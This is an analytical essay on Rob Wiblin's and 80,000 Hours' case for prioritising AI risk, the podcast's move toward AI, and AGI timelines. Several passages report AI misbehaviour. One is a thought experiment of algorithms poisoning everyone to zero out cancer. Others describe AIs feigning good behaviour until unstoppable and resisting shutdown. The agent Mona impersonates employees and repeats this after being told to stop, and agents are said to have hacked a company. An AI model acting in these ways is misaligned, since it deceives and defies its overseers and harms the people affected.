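# Rob Wiblin's case for AI risk as the most pressing career priority

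## Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours and the 2017 case for AI risk

Rob Wiblin is a researcher and interviewer who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches and advises on high-impact careers. According to the biography *Rob Wiblin* at Giving What We Can, he studied genetics and economics at the Australian National University, then worked as a research economist for Australian government agencies, including the Treasury and the Productivity Commission. He later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism in the UK. According to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*, he became its Director of Research in 2015 and the podcast launched in 2017. 80,000 Hours now presents the podcast as a show about AI.

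80,000 Hours is named after the rough length of a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Its founders, Benjamin Todd and Will MacAskill, were finishing their degrees when they looked for research on which careers help others most and found very little. Wiblin told that story to Ariel Conn in *Choosing a Career to Tackle the World's Biggest Problems* (2017), an interview for the Future of Life Institute. The organisation became part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others.

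In the same interview, Wiblin described how the group's choice of cause areas (broad problems to which people can devote money or careers) had shifted. It began with global health, because effort goes perhaps 10 to 100 times further in poor countries than in rich ones. Factory-farmed animals came next, because there are billions of them and very few charities work on their behalf. Then the group turned to people not yet born. If humanity lasts for many more generations, most of the people anyone could help are not alive today. That makes existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future potential, look very important. This last step rests on longtermism, the view that people today should treat the welfare of future generations as one of their most important moral concerns. Wiblin admitted to Conn that results are hardest to measure in this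 area, since a year without a nuclear war is almost no evidence of whether anyone's work to prevent one succeeded.

### What "most pressing" means

80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* defines a pressing problem as one where an extra year of work has a large effect. It need not be the problem doing the most harm. Mass immunisation of children saves many lives, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so the next person to join may change little. Wiblin's colleague Brenton Mayer, a career coach with a background in medicine, applied the same reasoning to doctors. He told Conn that a doctor in a rich country adds about five to ten years of healthy life for each year of work. Mayer thought few professions do better, but he would still prefer the next talented and altruistic person to work on existential risk.

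The immunisation example comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which Wiblin wrote. 80,000 Hours first published it in April 2016 and last updated it in October 2019. The framework splits the value of one more person into three factors:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

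The first term is scale, the good that solving the problem would do. The second is solvability, how much of the problem extra effort would solve. The third is neglectedness, the proportional increase in effort from adding one person, which is larger when fewer people already work on the problem. Multiplying the three terms cancels the intermediate quantities and leaves good done per person. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes a rewrite that changed solvability from a qualitative rating to the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve.

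The scoring was logarithmic. Two points meant a factor of ten, so a single point was worth the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, a user could simply add up the three scores. These are the main steps of the rubric:

| Points | Scale: reduction in extinction risk if solved | Neglectedness: direct annual spending | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort |
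|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – |
| 14 | 1% | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | – |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 million | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 0.01% |

The rubric measured scale by extinction risk, world output, the incomes of the poorest two billion people, and years of healthy life. It set conversion rates between these measures, so removing a 1% risk of extinction scored the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. Wiblin described the rates as extremely uncertain judgement calls and did not fully explain them. AI's place in the ranking depends heavily on these rates, and a reader who gives less weight to future generations would set them differently.

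Personal fit, meaning how well a person suits a problem, could add as many as four more points. Those four points represent a factor of 100 between someone who could lead the field and someone who could not bear to work in it. So a person could have good reason to choose a problem that scored several points lower.

### How AI scored

In 2016, 80,000 Hours announced a problem profile on AI in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*. A problem profile is its term for an article that assesses one world problem and how to work on it. Wiblin is the named author of the 2017 version, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, though he wrote it as "we", meaning the organisation. He gave AI 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability, a total of 27.

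All three scores follow from the rubric. Annual funding of $10 million scores 8 points. Wiblin thought that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%, which scores 4. He put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1 and 10%, and his score of 15 is midway between the rubric's scores for those two figures. But that column of the rubric refers to extinction, so the score fits only if "a serious catastrophe" is about as bad as extinction.

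80,000 Hours' *Smoking in the developing world* estimated that smoking took around 100 million years of healthy life annually and that spending against it was $100 million to $1 billion. On the rubric, those figures give smoking 12 for scale and 4 to 6 for neglectedness. AI therefore scores five to seven points higher, a factor of roughly 300 to 3,000, before counting solvability, and the organisation considered smoking quite intractable as well. Mayer told Conn that climate change came last among the four global risks under discussion, behind AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, probably because the world already spent some $300 billion a year on it. That level of spending gives climate change zero points for neglectedness, compared with eight for AI.

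Factory farming was also neglected, with spending under $100 million. When a reader later asked about the ranking in OmariZi's *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, someone replied on behalf of 80,000 Hours that the two problems rated similarly on neglectedness and solvability, but that AI was 100 to 1,000 times larger in scale, mainly because of existential risk and other very long-term effects. Anyone who rejects that judgement about scale loses most of the reason for ranking AI above factory farming.

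EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that the 2016 scores placed AI first of ten areas and rated it over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which came last. In his framework article, Wiblin discouraged readers from taking such ratios literally. He treated a difference of four points or more as grounds for reasonable confidence and a difference of up to three as a close call, and he rejected the idea that some problems really are 10,000 times better to work on than others.

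It also warned that narrowly defined problems tend to outscore broad ones. This applies to AI, because the $10 million covered only work aimed directly at safety and left out any work ordinary engineers were doing to make their systems reliable. The framework corrected for this by lowering the solvability score where such indirect effort is large, which makes the result depend even more on solvability, the factor Wiblin called the hardest to estimate.

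### The argument of the 2017 profile

Wiblin began by noting that farming transformed human life some 12,000 years before industry did so again around 1800. A growing number of experts, he wrote, expected a third such revolution this century, from machines far more intelligent than people. He then compared humans with gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do. Humans dominate the planet almost entirely because of their intelligence, so if machines overtake them in intelligence, the fate of humans may come to depend on machines in the same way.

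The profile cited AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as evidence that this might not be remote. AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, won four games out of five against one of the world's best players five months later, and then won 60 games in a row against top players. Some experts had expected the best humans to keep beating computers at Go for another decade. Wiblin also referred to a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists, 29 of whom replied. More than half of those 29 thought there was a better than even chance that, by 2050, machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is close to what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), and estimates of when it will arrive are known as AI timelines. With so few replies, the survey is weak evidence for any particular date, but it does show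 that some leading researchers took the possibility seriously.

Wiblin illustrated the danger of a badly specified goal with a story about a drug company. The company gives its algorithms more and more freedom to design and test compounds, since human supervision slows the work down and human ideas are usually worse. Eventually it tells them to reduce the incidence of cancer. The algorithms produce a drug that prevents cancer, and within a few years almost everyone takes it. The drug also contains a molecular clock, which one day releases a poison that kills every user. The algorithms had found that killing everyone early was the most effective way to drive the cancer rate to zero, and they made the drug prevent cancer so that it would be widely adopted.

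Wiblin stressed that the story was highly simplified and that the worry was about the general pattern. He wrote that almost any goal researchers had proposed for a superintelligent machine led to similar trouble. Switching the machine off would not help, he argued, since a sufficiently intelligent system would behave well until nobody could stop it. He compared such a system to a heat-seeking missile that does exactly what its makers programmed it to do. The comparison is the weakest part of the profile, because Wiblin had explained a few paragraphs earlier that modern programs learn for themselves how to reach a goal. It leaves out the difficulty that what a system learns in training may differ from anything its makers wrote down.

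The rest of Wiblin's case was that the problem was neglected. 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world worked directly on making AI safe. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems* now puts the number working on alignment and control at about 1,000. Spending on safety was expected to reach $9 million in 2017, up from $3 million in 2015, while more than 100 times as much went into making AI more powerful. Wiblin argued that with so few people in the field, the easiest and most useful discoveries had yet to be made.

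Wiblin described a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. He advised anyone capable of a computer science doctorate at a leading university to consider technical work. Others could go into policy or advocacy, or into management and operations, which account for around half the staff of a research organisation. He considered earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) a reasonable fallback.

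### Objections and replies

The profile listed several reasons for doubt. Some critics thought superhuman AI was a long way off. The economist Robin Hanson accepted that machines would eventually surpass people at everything, but expected the change to be too gradual and too widely spread for any one actor to gain great influence. Holden Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that designers could build AI as a passive tool instead of an active agent, but by 2017 he had changed his mind and represented one of the field's major funders. The machine learning academic Neil Lawrence doubted that anyone could make meaningful predictions so far ahead.

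Wiblin did not answer these critics one by one. He wrote that the organisation was not the best qualified to judge but had looked into the arguments and mostly sided with those who were worried about AI. Most of the experts he named as interviewees already worked on the problem or funded work on it, so that verdict carries less weight than it would with a broader sample. His main reply was that it is prudent to guard against a risk that is not certain, as people do when they buy fire insurance. This answers anyone who demands proof before spending anything, but malaria and nuclear weapons are also worth insuring against, so Wiblin needed the scores to show that the next person choosing a career should work on AI instead.

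Wiblin had several answers to the objection that work in 2017 was premature. Surveys suggested perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, and early work would be useful if that happened. Even if human-level AI was 50 years away, the solution might require a chain of insights, each depending on the one before, that researchers could not compress into the last few years. Early effort would also build institutions that could act later. He largely conceded that the problem might be too hard. Nobody knew how fast progress would be, and a person could accept the danger and still reasonably choose to work on something else.

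### From the scores to a cost per life

The following calculation, which is not Wiblin's, combines the figures in his profile with the added assumption that the catastrophe would kill all 7.5 billion people then alive.

Take the risk of 1 to 10% and reduce it by a hundredth, the effect Wiblin expected from doubling the effort. The risk falls by between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points. Multiplied by 7.5 billion, that is 750,000 to 7.5 million expected lives. The profile did not specify how long the doubling would have to last, and the cost depends on it:

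| Initial risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life, one extra year of funding ($10 million) | Cost per life, 100 extra years ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 750,000 | about $13 | about $1,300 |
| 10% | 7.5 million | about $1.30 | about $130 |

Because talent was scarcer than money, it is worth doing the same calculation in years of work. Under the rubric, $10 million is equivalent to 100 full-time staff. Each additional person would save 7,500 to 75,000 expected lives if one year of doubled effort were enough, or 75 to 750 per year worked if it took a century. By comparison, Mayer's doctor adds five to ten healthy years, a fraction of one life.

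Only the spending, headcount and world population figures in this calculation come from any sort of count. The 1 to 10% and the 1% were judgements, and there was little evidence for the 1% because the field was too young to have a track record. If doubling the effort removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, every cost in the table would rise a hundredfold, to as much as $130,000 per life. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the costs would be ten times as high. Counting future generations, as 80,000 Hours did, lowers the costs by a much larger factor.

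The calculation also assumes that extra effort helps. Wiblin warned that people working on strategy and policy could easily do more harm than good, for instance by convincing governments that AI would give them an edge over their rivals and so encouraging an arms race. In that case an extra person would add to the risk, and the same calculation would imply a large expected harm.

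## How AI came to dominate the podcast and the career advice, 2017 to 2026

80,000 Hours has ranked AI first among the world's problems since 2016, but for most of the following decade AI made up a minority of its podcast's coverage. How much of its own effort the organisation puts into AI depends on that ranking, but also on what an audience will listen to, what the staff have time for and how soon AGI seems likely to arrive. Its March 2025 strategy, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, acknowledges that the investment in AI had varied over time and between programmes. Its one-on-one advisers had already been favouring people interested in AI, while the podcast still covered a variety of topics.

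### A general-interest podcast, 2017 to 2024

By September 2025, 80,000 Hours had tagged 74 of the podcast's 243 episodes, or 30%, with AI. AI was the most common problem tag, ahead of institutional decision-making (41), catastrophic pandemics (26), nuclear war (22), global health (21) and factory farming (17). An episode can have several tags, so the 74 include some interviews that also covered other subjects. They also include most of the AI episodes from the first eight months of 2025, when most episodes were about AI, so the average for 2017 to 2024 was below 30%.

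Concern about AI within effective altruism may have softened around 2020, though AI stayed at the top of the ranking throughout. That year the podcast released an interview with Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, that scrutinised the classic arguments for AI risk, including the kind made in the 2017 profile. Garfinkel later recalled that concern had softened around that time, but added that his memory might be exaggerated and his experience unrepresentative. Another member of the movement replied that the description mostly did not match their own experience.

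In 2022, 80,000 Hours published a new problem profile on AI by Benjamin Hilton. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 10%, the top of the range Wiblin had given five years earlier. He also estimated that about 300 people worked directly on the problem and that spending on it was about $50 million a year. Since the 2017 profile, the number of people in the field had roughly tripled and spending had grown fivefold.

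On the old scoring rubric, these changes nearly cancel out. A 10% risk scores 16 for scale, one point more than Wiblin's score. Spending of $50 million scores about 6.6 for neglectedness, 1.4 points less than before. The total falls by less than half a point, well within the margin for a close call in Wiblin's framework. Hilton's higher risk estimate mattered for the ranking mainly because it offset the growth of the field.

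Wiblin gave a personal reason for the podcast's mixed schedule. He said in 2023 that he had done fewer interviews about AI partly because the subject scared him, until ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, forced the matter. The effect on the schedule was smaller than that suggests. 80,000 Hours keeps a list of episodes on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, which covers August 2023 to April 2026:

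| Period | Episodes listed | Mainly about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2023 | 18 | 7 | 39% |
| 2024 | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| 2025 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| January to April 2026 | 12 | 9 | 75% |

These counts are based on episode titles, not tags. An episode counts as an AI episode if its title is mainly about AI systems, their effects, the companies that build them or the possibility of digital minds. Each part of a two-part interview counts as a separate episode, as does each compilation and short emergency episode. The list omits episodes 193 and 215, and some titles are hard to classify. The 2024 figure would rise to 31% if it included an interview about factory farming that also covered how AI would affect animals, and another about why household robots have not arrived.

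The podcast's focus on AI increased sharply between 2024 and 2025 under any reasonable sorting of the episode titles. In 2024, two years into the ChatGPT boom, the podcast still covered pregnancy, housing policy, insect sentience, the intelligence of fish and a founder who had shut down her own charity. In 2025, only six episodes were not mainly about AI, and one of those was a compilation of the year's highlights.

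### The March 2025 strategy

80,000 Hours gave three main reasons for concentrating on AGI. It thought it plausible that the leading AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. It also thought there was limited time to influence the technology before laws and norms were set. And it believed it could help more people do so, but did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well while also producing new work on everything else.

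The first reason matters most. The 2017 profile had argued that AI safety was worth working on even if human-level AI was 50 years away, and an organisation that believes this has time to build its audience slowly with interviews on many subjects. If AGI may arrive within five years, someone who discovers the podcast through an episode on vaccines and becomes interested in AI three years later has little time left to contribute. A person could therefore rank AI first and still reject the strategy, because they expected AGI later or thought a broad organisation would eventually bring more people into AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledged both disagreements and called the change a bet that might not succeed.

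The cost of covering other problems differed between programmes, and so did the changes:

- Articles changed most, because a writer working on another subject is not writing about AI. 80,000 Hours told readers to assume it would release no new articles unrelated to making AGI go well for the foreseeable future. It would do little or no research into careers in other cause areas.
- The job board kept its other listings, since adding them takes little away from the search for AI jobs, but it raised the standard they had to meet.
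- The podcast would give more of its attention to AI, with some room for judgement about guests who might draw a large audience.

Existing articles and episodes stayed online, though the organisation might promote them less. It went ahead with a commercially published edition of its general career guide, which was nearly finished and already had a book deal. It still believed that some people trying to do the most good should work on other problems, which follows from the importance it gives to personal fit.

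The organisation's focus on AI also covered work that was not directly about AI. The test for new work was "How much does this work help make AI go better?" Advice on preventing engineered pandemics qualified where advances in AI made such pandemics more likely. The organisation even accepted an update on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, but acknowledged that it had to decide such cases one at a time.

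### The podcast in 2025 and 2026

Michelle Hutchinson, who had taken over the podcast's strategy so that Wiblin could concentrate on hosting, set out its plans in November 2025 in *Changes to the 80k podcast* (Hutchinson, 2025). The show had about 127,000 subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts. The team wanted to hire more people, release more episodes and try new formats. It expected about 80% of episodes to be about AI for the foreseeable future, a level the podcast had already reached by the count above.

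Hutchinson argued that the podcast deserved the investment because it had a record of influencing people. In a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on global catastrophic risks, 80,000 Hours was a leading influence on people's interest in such work. Of those it had significantly influenced, 45% said the podcast was an important part of that influence. A 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement gave similar results. This is good evidence that long interviews can change careers. But both surveys came before the change of focus, when most episodes were about subjects other than AI, so they don't show whether a podcast mostly about AI would do as well.

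Soon afterwards, 80,000 Hours changed how it described the podcast. Around September 2025, it was still advertising in-depth conversations about "the world's most pressing problems", but by spring 2026 it was promising "The most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won’t hear anywhere else." Zershaaneh Qureshi had joined Wiblin and Luisa Rodriguez as a host, and by August 80,000 Hours listed a fourth, Tom Reed. Wiblin was also making short video essays as well as long interviews. In one, about 20 minutes long, he examined whether AI models could start operating without permission inside the companies that built them. In another, he attacked a widely quoted statistic that 95% of corporate AI trials fail.

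The podcast still covered other subjects, including the risks of a ceasefire in Ukraine. In April 2026 it released a four-hour compilation on global health with 17 past guests, but this reused old interviews, which takes much less work than finding and preparing for new guests. The show's web page now directs newcomers to a guide to using their careers to reduce risks from AI, which 80,000 Hours suggests could be their "life's most impactful work".

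### The dispute over specialising

In a comment on the strategy post on the EA Forum, a reader called Rocky argued that effective altruism was losing one of its most trusted entry points. 80,000 Hours had spent 13 years building a website that ranked well in searches, a recognised name and the trust of people with many different priorities, and newer and smaller projects could not soon replace it. Rocky wanted the AI work to go ahead under a separate name and at least a lean version of the original organisation to continue alongside it. Part of the argument holds even for someone who expects AGI within five years, because the world would then need specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work immediately, including those who do not believe the forecasts about AI.

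An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that the organisation had considered a separate website and might still create one. But that would not settle what to do with its existing staff and main site, which did not reflect how urgent the organisation thought AI was. Staying broad, the staff member argued, would also miss other audiences and fail to tell readers honestly what the organisation believed. The staff member agreed that work on nuclear weapons, pandemics and present suffering remained valuable, and pointed out that the older material was still available to people who doubted that AI would matter much.

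In the same reply, 80,000 Hours described the change as less of a break than Rocky feared, because it had ranked AI first for years. The ranking was indeed not new, but Rocky was objecting to the loss of effort on everything else. Someone choosing a career in animal welfare in 2024 could ignore the ranking and still expect new interviews and articles on the subject. Old articles also become less useful as organisations close and jobs change. 80,000 Hours accepted that other areas would become more neglected. It welcomed new projects to fill the gap, such as a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security, and mentioned two existing ones, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. By its own reasoning about neglectedness, its withdrawal made advising on those areas a better use of other people's time.

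Listeners made a related complaint about the podcast. Matt Lerner, commenting under Hutchinson's post, considered AI critically important but was listening less and sharing fewer episodes with people outside the movement. He said many of those people were sick of hearing about AI, whereas in the past they might have listened to three hours on vaccines, subscribed, and come across AI later. Another commenter had recommended the show to dozens of people over the years but to nobody since the change. A third, who worked in AI and cared about safety, found the new episodes repetitive and had friends who would no longer listen to them.

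These were regular readers of the EA Forum, so their reactions are weak evidence about viewers who discover an episode on YouTube, where most of the podcast's recent growth had come from. Hutchinson said that viewers there rarely found new episodes through a subscription. She also said the team was less focused on university students, because they take longer to be in a position to help. Both points make a loyal general audience less valuable to the organisation than it used to be. Still, Lerner worried mainly about influential people who had no settled view of AI and would never choose a podcast about it. Without them, he wrote, the show risked "preaching to various existing choirs".

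Wiblin conceded much of this. In a comment listed on his EA Forum profile and dated 19 November 2025, he wrote that he had independently begun to worry about the show being "too narrow and repetitive this year". In a second comment that day, he agreed that the podcast had moved too far from what people had liked about it and concluded that he needed more unexpected guests and a wider range of topics.

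Wiblin did not promise to bring the old show back. He thought the best strategy might involve being less interesting in general, citing the AI Policy Podcast, which he found much duller than his own show had been but very influential. A podcast can do good by persuading newcomers or by giving useful material to people who are already persuaded. An interview that repeats familiar points may bore a subscriber but still persuade a stranger who finds it through YouTube's recommendations. AI's share of episodes was 75% in the first months of 2026, down from 80% the year before, but the difference means little because there were only 12 episodes in those months. The AI episodes were more varied, with interviews on nuclear deterrence, the politics of automated labour and AI-designed genomes.

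Yarrow Bouchard, another commenter, asked for guests who doubted that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would lead to AGI, and suggested the AI researchers François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, among others. Bouchard argued that even a host who was 95% sure of being right would learn from having to explain why such people were wrong, and would get better at persuading listeners who shared their doubts. A listener called HillaryfromCanada thought the guests came from too narrow a range of countries and backgrounds to give a good picture of the risks.

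Hutchinson thanked Bouchard for the suggestions, agreed with another commenter that it was crucial to find different things to cover, and accepted that AI risk would take much more work to understand. Since then, Dean Ball, whose interview was already planned, has argued on the show that it is too soon to regulate AI, and the philosopher Toby Ord returned in August 2026 for an episode on where AGI timelines go wrong. But none of the three researchers Bouchard suggested appears in the guest index that 80,000 Hours published in July 2026. Their absence matters more on a specialist show, because the case for specialising depends on AGI arriving soon, and they are among the best-known people who question the usual route to it.

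Critics also wanted 80,000 Hours to state what would make it reverse course, and the strategy did not. 80,000 Hours said it would identify signs that the plan was going wrong, such as new information about the path of AI or about its own ability to help, and would revisit its priorities after 2025. It also set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing the overall approach. A promise to stay open-minded is hard to enforce, particularly after an organisation has hired staff and rewritten its podcast's description around the strategy. Its own reasons for the strategy suggest conditions it could have set, such as a forecast that moved AGI well beyond 2030, or enough other groups advising people on AI careers that its own contribution added little.

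## Wiblin's argument from 2023 to 2026

Wiblin gave the fullest account of his own view in August 2023, when his colleague Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for the podcast. They ran out of time and never recorded the rest. *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), released in February 2025, combines about an hour of the conversation with clips from past interviews. In a new introduction, Wiblin said he would no longer put everything the same way, but was relieved at how well the conversation had held up.

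### Tools and agents

Wiblin started from the view that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from whether people see AI as a tool or an agent. People who see it as a tool, like a word processor, expect at worst that it will malfunction or that criminals will misuse it, while those who see it as an agent that acts to achieve goals expect people to have to share the world with it. He said he would not be very worried either if he thought of AI as one more machine in a factory. He was generalising from his reading and interviews. People who already fear AI may also find it easier to picture as an agent, which would explain part of the pattern.

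Wiblin agreed that the ChatGPT of 2023 was not an agent, but argued that people would build agents, mainly because they would be so useful. A chatbot needs its user to direct every step, whereas a manager wants to give an assistant a goal and hear back only when something is unclear. Some scientists would also build agents for the glory of creating a digital person, and Wiblin thought that if even a tenth of the field tried, they would make a lot of progress. War was another reason, because people are slow compared with AI, and a country that checked each decision its systems made could lose to one that did not.

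Wiblin replied to people who doubted that agents were possible by pointing out that humans exist. The human genome is not very complicated, and much of it concerns guts and skin, yet it produces brains with goals and a sense of time. This shows that agents are possible but does not show when they will arrive, and Rodriguez pointed out that evolution had taken a very long time. Wiblin did not think the date mattered much to the argument. People should worry about 2027 if intelligence was easy to create, and about 2040 if it was hard.

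He called these future systems "machine people", which he admitted was a little naughty. He wanted to stop listeners from thinking of them as toasters. He did not mean that they would be human or even conscious, since a machine that felt nothing could still try to take over. But the phrase suggests motives that evolution gave to animals and that training need not give to machines. Wiblin raised this himself in one of the clips, an interview with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. He noted that mice left no offspring if they did not avoid death, but that nothing similar selects for AI models that avoid being switched off. A model might still resist because it had worked out that it could not reach its goal once it was off.

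Wiblin thought the last step, that new beings with their own goals are dangerous, was obvious even without technical knowledge, but he supported it less than any other step. He said the arrival of such beings might be really good or really bad, depending on the goals that training gives them. Shah saw nothing incoherent in an AI whose goal is to help people do what they want. The argument gives good reason to study the problem, but Wiblin attached no probability to disaster, which is needed to judge whether AI should come before other problems.

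He also considered the reply that people will see the danger and stop it. He said those who believe this should join the effort instead of telling everyone not to worry. That is a fair answer to complacency, but whether it gives someone a reason to choose this career depends on how many people have already joined. If enough have, the next person can do more good elsewhere.

### Why superintelligence is no longer needed

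The 2017 profile compared humans with gorillas, and its argument relied on machines becoming far more intelligent than people. By 2023 Wiblin was saying that his conclusion did not depend on superintelligence, because agents with their own goals and large technological advantages could be a serious problem without outthinking everyone. Holden Karnofsky, who represented a major funder of the field in 2017, made a related point in another clip, describing AI as a second advanced species that would be worrying if it became more capable than people or simply more numerous. But he doubted that even a hostile takeover would kill everyone, since the AIs might give up very little by leaving people one planet.

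Wiblin had also changed his account of where bad goals come from. In 2017 he had compared a dangerous AI to a missile that does exactly what its makers programmed it to do. He told Shah that this way of thinking might be left over from a time when researchers expected to write an AI's goals explicitly. In practice, he said, models pick up their goals from examples, and nobody can examine the finished system to find out what those goals are. This account better fits how companies build AI, and it makes the danger harder to rule out by choosing instructions carefully.

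In 2009 or 2010, when he knew nothing about neural networks or machine learning, Wiblin accepted the basic idea that AI could be a turning point in history. He relied on abstract reasoning about intelligence, evolution and the human mind. He acknowledged that people who prefer to reason from existing systems could find this very suspicious, because it suggests that the technical evidence was never what persuaded him. That suspicion is reasonable, because a belief that came before the evidence deserves credit only for predictions that could have turned out wrong. The prediction that people would build agents could have failed, but the claim that "this is obviously dangerous" is much harder to test.

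### What worried him less

Some of Wiblin's fears had eased by 2023. His colleague Benjamin Hilton had persuaded him that many people, including Wiblin, were "reasoning from the limit", imagining what a godlike intelligence would do and then assuming that a model due in a few years would do the same. Wiblin thought an explosive rise in capabilities over days or months was possible but that years or decades were more likely. He expected the next few models to have limited knowledge and computing power and to get by imperfectly, much as people do. Researchers would only have to keep each new model under control, with help from the models before it.

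Gradual progress would make the problem more solvable, which matters for career choice. Governments would have time to act, and ordinary safety research on today's models would carry over to later ones. Wiblin added that if AI did start improving itself explosively, "we're in deep water".

He was also less worried than many people about jobs and misinformation. He no longer expected ChatGPT to cause mass layoffs within a couple of years, because businesses would need people to work out how to use it. He expected that to change once AI could manage its own adoption within a company. On misinformation, he argued that propagandists had never been short of text but lacked an audience that trusted them, which AI would not easily provide.

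### Agents in 2026

People have now built the agents Wiblin predicted. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, dismissed AI agents as slop in October 2025, but two months later he called them an earthquake in his profession. A new generation of coding agents had changed his mind, and other programmers were especially impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin (2026) reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours.

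Wiblin was right about why people would want agents. Programmers adopted them once delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it. His prediction of how agents would be developed was less accurate, because he expected developers to join together separate systems for vision, language and planning. By his own later account, companies mostly used more data and computing power, until models made so few mistakes at each step that they could complete tasks with many steps.

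Agents are much worse at work with no clear measure of success. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona manages two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband. It also invented a floor plan for an application to the police and ordered 120 eggs for a café that cannot cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On AA-Briefcase, a test that simulates a month of office work, the best model fully completed only about 3% of the tasks. The assistant Wiblin described in 2023 exists for programming but not yet for running a business.

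Mona also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. After its operators told it to stop, it tried again in another employee's name. Mona was using forbidden means to do its assigned job, which is a failure of control but less serious than an agent pursuing its own goals. Break-ins by AI agents are also no longer hypothetical, because after Wiblin recorded the episode, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

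### How soon

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, February 2026) tries to explain why AGI timelines shortened in early 2025 and then lengthened. They shortened after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The heads of the leading companies began to talk of AGI within a few years. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, described AI research automating itself in 2027, although even its writers expected this to take longer.

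Wiblin gave several reasons for the later reversal. Companies had improved the new models with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach the right answer and so works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Many people hoped the skill would carry over to tasks such as organising an event, but it mostly did not. He also thought over two-thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think. Going from no thinking time to one minute was feasible, but the world did not have enough chips to give models 10 or 100 minutes for everyday questions. Scaling up the training also looked likely to need a lot of computing power. Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older method of learning to predict the next word.

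Better coding also did not mean that AI would soon take over AI research. Researchers do much besides write code, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. When the *AI 2027* team accounted for this increasing difficulty, their forecast became one to two years later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025.

Wiblin was not confident in this explanation, because companies had run into diminishing returns several times before and had always found something else to scale up. He rejected the idea that AI had stalled. OpenAI spent $4,500 a question to pass a difficult reasoning test in late 2024, and a year later it matched the result for $11 a question. Forecasters who were optimistic about AI had expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached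 $30 billion.

Wiblin said he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027, but he found it imaginable in 2028 and thought it began to look plausible in 2029 or 2030. He also saw a very real chance that it would take much longer. He argued that the years from 2028 to 2032 mattered most because until then the industry could grow by taking chips, electricity and staff from the rest of the economy. After that it would have to wait for the world to produce more, and progress would slow. He had first heard a version of this argument in a 2023 interview with the researcher Carl Shulman.

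Wiblin concluded that even long timelines for advanced AI had become short. Well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun now thought an AI that could replace a human worker was about ten years away, which Wiblin did not consider a comfortable amount of time to prepare. The date still affects what a person should do, because someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish too late if AI research is automated in 2029, but in good time if that takes until 2036.

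By July, Wiblin was calling the essay perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published, because coding agents had taken off while he was finishing it. He had also concluded that longer thinking time explained less of the progress than he had believed.

The clearest later evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In July Wiblin reported that the horizon had doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and about every four months since then, an eightfold increase per year. The best models had effectively reached the top of METR's scale, because METR had not been able to design standard tasks that were hard enough. In an earlier analysis, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found a similar trend, with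 a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In February Wiblin had seen reasons for progress to slow in 2026, but by July this measure showed no slowdown.

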